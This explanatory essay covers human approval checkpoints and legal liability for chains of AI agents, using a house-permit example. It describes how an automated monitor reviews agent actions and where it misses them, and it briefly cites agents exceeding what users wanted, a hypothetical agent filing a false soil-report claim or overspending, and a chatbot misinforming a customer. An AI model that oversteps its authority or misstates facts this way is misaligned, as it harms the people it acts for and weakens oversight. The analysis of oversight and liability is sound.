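Anthropic argues that constant approval requests have become a formality and that software should make most of these decisions. In its study with the paid testers, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%.

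In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default in Claude Code for most plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project, which the user can reverse. A separate model reviews every other action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. After the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

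The check also covers handoffs. A worker agent receives the scheduler's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a task the user never asked for can look authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the scheduler assigns it, and reviews the worker's actions before the worker returns its results.

There are good reasons not to rely on this alone. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its study used plainly dangerous commands. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the earlier version missed 17%. In most of those cases it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The owner's request for a house "ready for a permit" could lead to the same mistake, because a model could treat it as consent to file.

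In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of clicking "OK" but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. He would put more effort into keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement during the run, but it can't cover the tools an agent needs for its job.

The case for automation is strongest for frequent, routine actions, where people do badly and software doesn't get tired. It is much weaker for rare decisions that depend on what the owner wants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' 13.6% is also a poor guide to how someone would handle a single request to file plans for their own house.

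### Checkpoints for the house

The house chain could work with five kinds of checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Who decides | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Owner | The plan and the chain's assumptions |
| After a design passes the zoning and cost checks | Owner | Floor plan, total cost and open questions |
| Before the application is final | Structural engineer | Loads, spans, calculations and soil report |
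| Before any order or payment | Owner | Recipient, amount and refund terms |
| Before filing | Owner | The exact version and the status of every condition |

The opening checkpoint is there because a wrong assumption, such as the number of storeys, affects everything after it.

The design checkpoint comes after the automated checks so that the owner doesn't spend time on a house that is illegal or too expensive. It comes before the detailed drawings because software can't predict whether the owner will like the kitchen, and changing it later would mean repeating the structural check and the estimate.

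An engineer has to review the structure because the owner couldn't recognise a missing load. Payments need approval because the chain may not get the money back. One approval could cover several small purchases up to a limit, which would keep the number of requests low.

The filing checkpoint needs the most care. Once software has confirmed the soil report and the design version, the owner needs evidence they can check. An owner shown only "zoning: passed" for the illegal 36-foot house could not have seen the fault, but one shown "lot 50 feet, house 36 feet, side yards 7 feet, minimum for two storeys 8 feet" could have, without knowing anything about building codes.

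If the owner spends 10 minutes on the plan, 20 on the design, 5 on each of two payments and 30 on the filing, the whole project takes 70 minutes of their attention. Searches, cost estimates and trial designs need no approval, because the chain can repeat them and nothing leaves the firm.

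## Who is legally responsible for what a chain does

Software cannot own money, hold a licence or appear in court, so when a chain signs, files or designs something, courts look for a person or company behind it to hold responsible. In the house example, who that is differs between signing a contract with a builder, filing a permit application that contains a false statement, and issuing structural drawings with an error. The rules described here are mostly American and vary by state.

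The word "agent" is confusing here because in law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for somebody else, and others can hold it to its duties. An AI agent has no such status. US contract law calls software that acts without human review an "electronic agent" and treats it as a tool.

### Signing with a builder

Suppose the owner tells the chain to hire a builder for at most $250,000. A summary omits the limit, and an agent accepts a quote of $262,000. The owner first learns of this when the builder asks for a deposit.

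A contract that a chain makes probably binds the chain's owner. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that gives electronic records and signatures legal effect. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Minnesota's version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their behaviour.

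The drafters reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. In 1999 they foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to adapt the definition. An owner could therefore argue that a modern agent is more than a tool, but the argument seems weak against a builder who had no way of knowing about the spending limit. Even a human representative's private spending limit usually doesn't affect an outsider who reasonably believed the representative had authority.

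The Act's special rule for mistakes would not help the owner either. It protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the software gave no chance to correct it. A builder who typed $162,000 instead of $262,000 into the owner's bidding system could cancel by reporting the error promptly, returning anything received and keeping no benefit. The parties cannot remove this protection by contract. But the drafters leave errors made by the software itself to the general law of mistake.

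That law helps mainly when the other side should have noticed the mistake. If the agent orders 110 windows for a house whose drawings show 11, the builder has reason to know of the mistake, and the owner could probably cancel the order. But a price of $262,000 looks ordinary, so the owner would probably have to pay it or compensate the builder for backing out.

In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and the trading firm B2C2, whose software had sold currency at about 250 times the market price. To determine whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when writing the software. This test is harder to apply to a language model because it sets the terms of a deal while it runs, so there may be no earlier human decision for a court to examine.

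### A false statement in the application

If the permit agent writes that a soil report has confirmed firm ground when nobody has ordered one, the application still counts as the owner's. The model law by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws covers dealings with government as well as business. According to its comments, a record comes from the person operating a machine, not from the machine.

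Laws against false statements to officials usually require the person to have known that the statement was false. A town can often revoke a building permit without proving that. The International Residential Code, a model code behind most US house-building rules, allows officials to revoke a permit based on incorrect information. An owner who didn't know about the error could therefore avoid punishment but lose the permit, and still owe the builder for the delay.

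Other people may also rely on the false statement. The best-known ruling on such a case comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

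The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Rivers found that all five were proven. The airline was responsible for everything on its website, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

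*AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a California bill by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, reports that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In its decision, the tribunal used the phrase to describe what that argument amounted to.

By the same reasoning, a lender who read "soil report: confirmed" in the owner's loan request might have a claim, even if the true condition appeared elsewhere in the file. But a court might expect a lender to ask for the report itself, and the tribunal based the airline's duty on its relationship with a customer. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't show whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

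### Drawings that need a professional's seal

US states require a licensed architect or engineer to seal many kinds of building drawings, and whoever seals them takes professional responsibility for them. Many states exempt small houses, but a town may still ask for an engineer's seal on an unusual foundation.

Architects may seal only work over which they had what their rules usually call "responsible control", and engineers only work over which they had what is usually called "responsible charge". The model law for architects describes responsible control as the control and detailed knowledge that a competent architect would normally have *while* the drawings are being prepared. Some states add that reviewing and correcting someone else's finished drawings is not enough.

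The timing of the engineer's involvement matters a great deal in an agent chain. If the chain designs the foundation overnight and an engineer checks and seals it in the morning, the engineer may break the rule even if every dimension is right. The engineer can leave calculations to software, as engineers long have, but should set the loads, choose the method and settle the assumptions about the soil before the structural agent starts. An engineer's checkpoint just before the application is final, as in the house example, could come too late.

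Suppose the engineer seals drawings for a foundation designed for firm ground, but the ground is soft and the walls crack. The licensing board can discipline the engineer, and the owner can sue for professional negligence. The engineer's employer will usually be liable too. Neither the engineer nor the employer could defend the drawings by saying that the structural agent had reported no problem, because checking what the design assumes about the ground is part of the engineer's job.

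### Suing over the damage

Suppose repairing the foundation costs $40,000 and the owner sues the design firm that ran the chain. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removes one possible defence by barring a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts gives the effective date as 1 January 2026.

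The owner still has to prove the case, for example by showing that the firm was careless. The firm may dispute causation by arguing that the builder poured a shallower foundation than the drawings showed, or it may argue that the owner was partly at fault for ignoring a request for a soil test. It may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

This last argument may be hard to separate from the forbidden one, and courts will have to draw the line between them. Another analysis of the bill, California Legislature's *AB 316*, describes it as an attempt to bar the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably. Yet the enacted text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Presumably a firm can show that it tested the chain thoroughly and had no warning of this kind of error, but cannot argue that the agent's independence alone excuses it.

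The law may change few outcomes, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. AI companies had instead relied on free-speech rights, a federal law that protects online services, or gaps in the plaintiff's case. The bill's opponents, a technology association and the state's chamber of commerce, feared it would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system worked. A late amendment clarified which evidence defendants could still present.

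The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet interpreted it.

Under the directive, the makers of a finished product and of a defective component can both be liable, and neither can exclude this liability by contract. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This could help the owner of the cracked house, who would otherwise have to explain how a condition disappeared between two agents.

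The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of a refused permit. It also doesn't cover services themselves, so an engineer's advice would remain under ordinary negligence law, while the design software could count as a product. It is less clear how courts will treat a bad drawing from software that otherwise works as its maker intended.

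### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have both written guidance specifically for agents. IMDA, which also built the ARCHER plan checker, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. NIST published its design principles on 27 October, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them.

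| Subject | Singapore's framework | NIST's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own, tied to a person, department or supervising agent | Each agent has its own, traceable to whoever launched it |
| Permissions | Only what the task needs, and no more than the authorising person has | Minimal, temporary and revocable |
| Logs | Actions, decisions and delegations of authority | A record that the agent cannot alter and that reveals tampering |
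| People | Named duties for each team, and approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | Involvement when the stakes rise |

NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell who did what. The identity rule addresses this problem. If the permit agent uses the owner's password, the town's portal will record only that the owner filed. With its own identity, the agent could leave an entry such as "permit agent, for the owner, design version 3". The application is the owner's either way, but the second record would help the owner show which company's software made the mistake.

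IMDA notes that existing identity systems are usually built around a single individual and struggle when agents start further agents. An earlier NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked for comments on how to link an agent's actions to a human's permission, but deferred the question of outside agents from untrusted sources. The builder's agent would be an outside agent to the owner's chain. The October principles cover consumer uses as well as companies, but NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all the principles.

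None of this guidance is binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes compliance as voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* says NIST's guidelines are likely to become standards in practice without being law. A judge could still consider such guidance when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care.

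The same is true of ten incident-handling practices that NIST issued with two US security agencies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming that it has stopped before agents resume work. The practices are also voluntary, and they concern AI developers' training and testing, so they would not cover a design firm's daily use of a chain.

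### When every supplier acted reasonably

The foundation could have cracked without anyone being clearly careless. The model maker tested its model and warned that summaries can omit details. The scheduler vendor documented how its product shortens messages. The soil-map provider correctly returned an error when its service was down. The design firm tested the chain on 50 ordinary lots, and the engineer reviewed the results. The failure arose from how these parts combined, when a shortened message left out the only mention that the soil map could not be opened.

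The owner may have little recourse under negligence law, because each company can show that it took reasonable care with its own part. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD deals with a similar gap. Suppliers test their agents within their own software but may not test them across several companies' systems, so MSD confines these agents to their suppliers' platforms by default. This would be hard for a house chain, whose purpose is to pass work between specialised tools.

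Contracts can leave more of the loss with the design firm. Suppose the model maker's terms limit its liability to what the customer paid. If the firm spent $240 on the model for this house, it could recover at most $240 of the $40,000 from the model maker, even if the model plainly caused the loss. IMDA advises companies to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider the project if gaps remain, but a small design firm may be unable to change a large supplier's terms.

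There is a good argument for holding the company that deploys the chain liable for the whole loss. It chose to use agents for this job, set their permissions and knows what a mistake would cost. The owner also knows where to find the company, and wouldn't have to work out which of four suppliers' software failed.

Making one firm bear the whole loss also gives it a reason to pay for worthwhile checks. Suppose an extra soil check costs $20 per house and prevents a $40,000 failure in one house out of 1,000, saving an average of $40 per house. If the law instead divided every loss equally among four companies, each would save only $10 by paying $20, and perhaps none would do it. They could agree to share the cost, but somebody would have to organise that.

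The same arithmetic can justify making suppliers share the liability. If the scheduler vendor could prevent the failure for every customer at $2 per house, it would be wasteful for each design firm to spend $20. But a vendor that never pays for failures has less reason to prevent them. The deploying firm may also be unable to see inside the products it buys, as IMDA acknowledges, so it cannot always find the defect it has to pay for.

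Courts may allow claims against companies other than the one that deployed the system. In 2024 a US federal judge let a job applicant's discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That early ruling let the case continue but did not find Workday liable. California's law also applies to those who develop or modify AI, not only those who use it.

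How much the owner recovers depends on the liability rule as well as each company's share of the fault. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault for a $40,000 loss to the design firm, 30% to the scheduler vendor and 20% to the model maker, and the vendor is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the owner loses $12,000. If the owner can collect the full $40,000 from any of them, the design firm or the model maker has to cover the vendor's share. The EU directive uses the second rule for companies liable for the same damage.

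It seems better for a design firm to be fully liable to its customer and to have an effective right to recover from suppliers whose products were defective. The customer then has one company to sue, and suppliers still pay for their mistakes. This arrangement would require limits on contract terms that cap a supplier's liability at a trivial amount.

This arrangement does not help an owner who buys a subscription and runs the chain alone, because the owner is then both the deploying party and the victim, with no design firm to sue. Any compensation would have to come from the suppliers, unless a licensed engineer sealed the drawings or the builder was also at fault.
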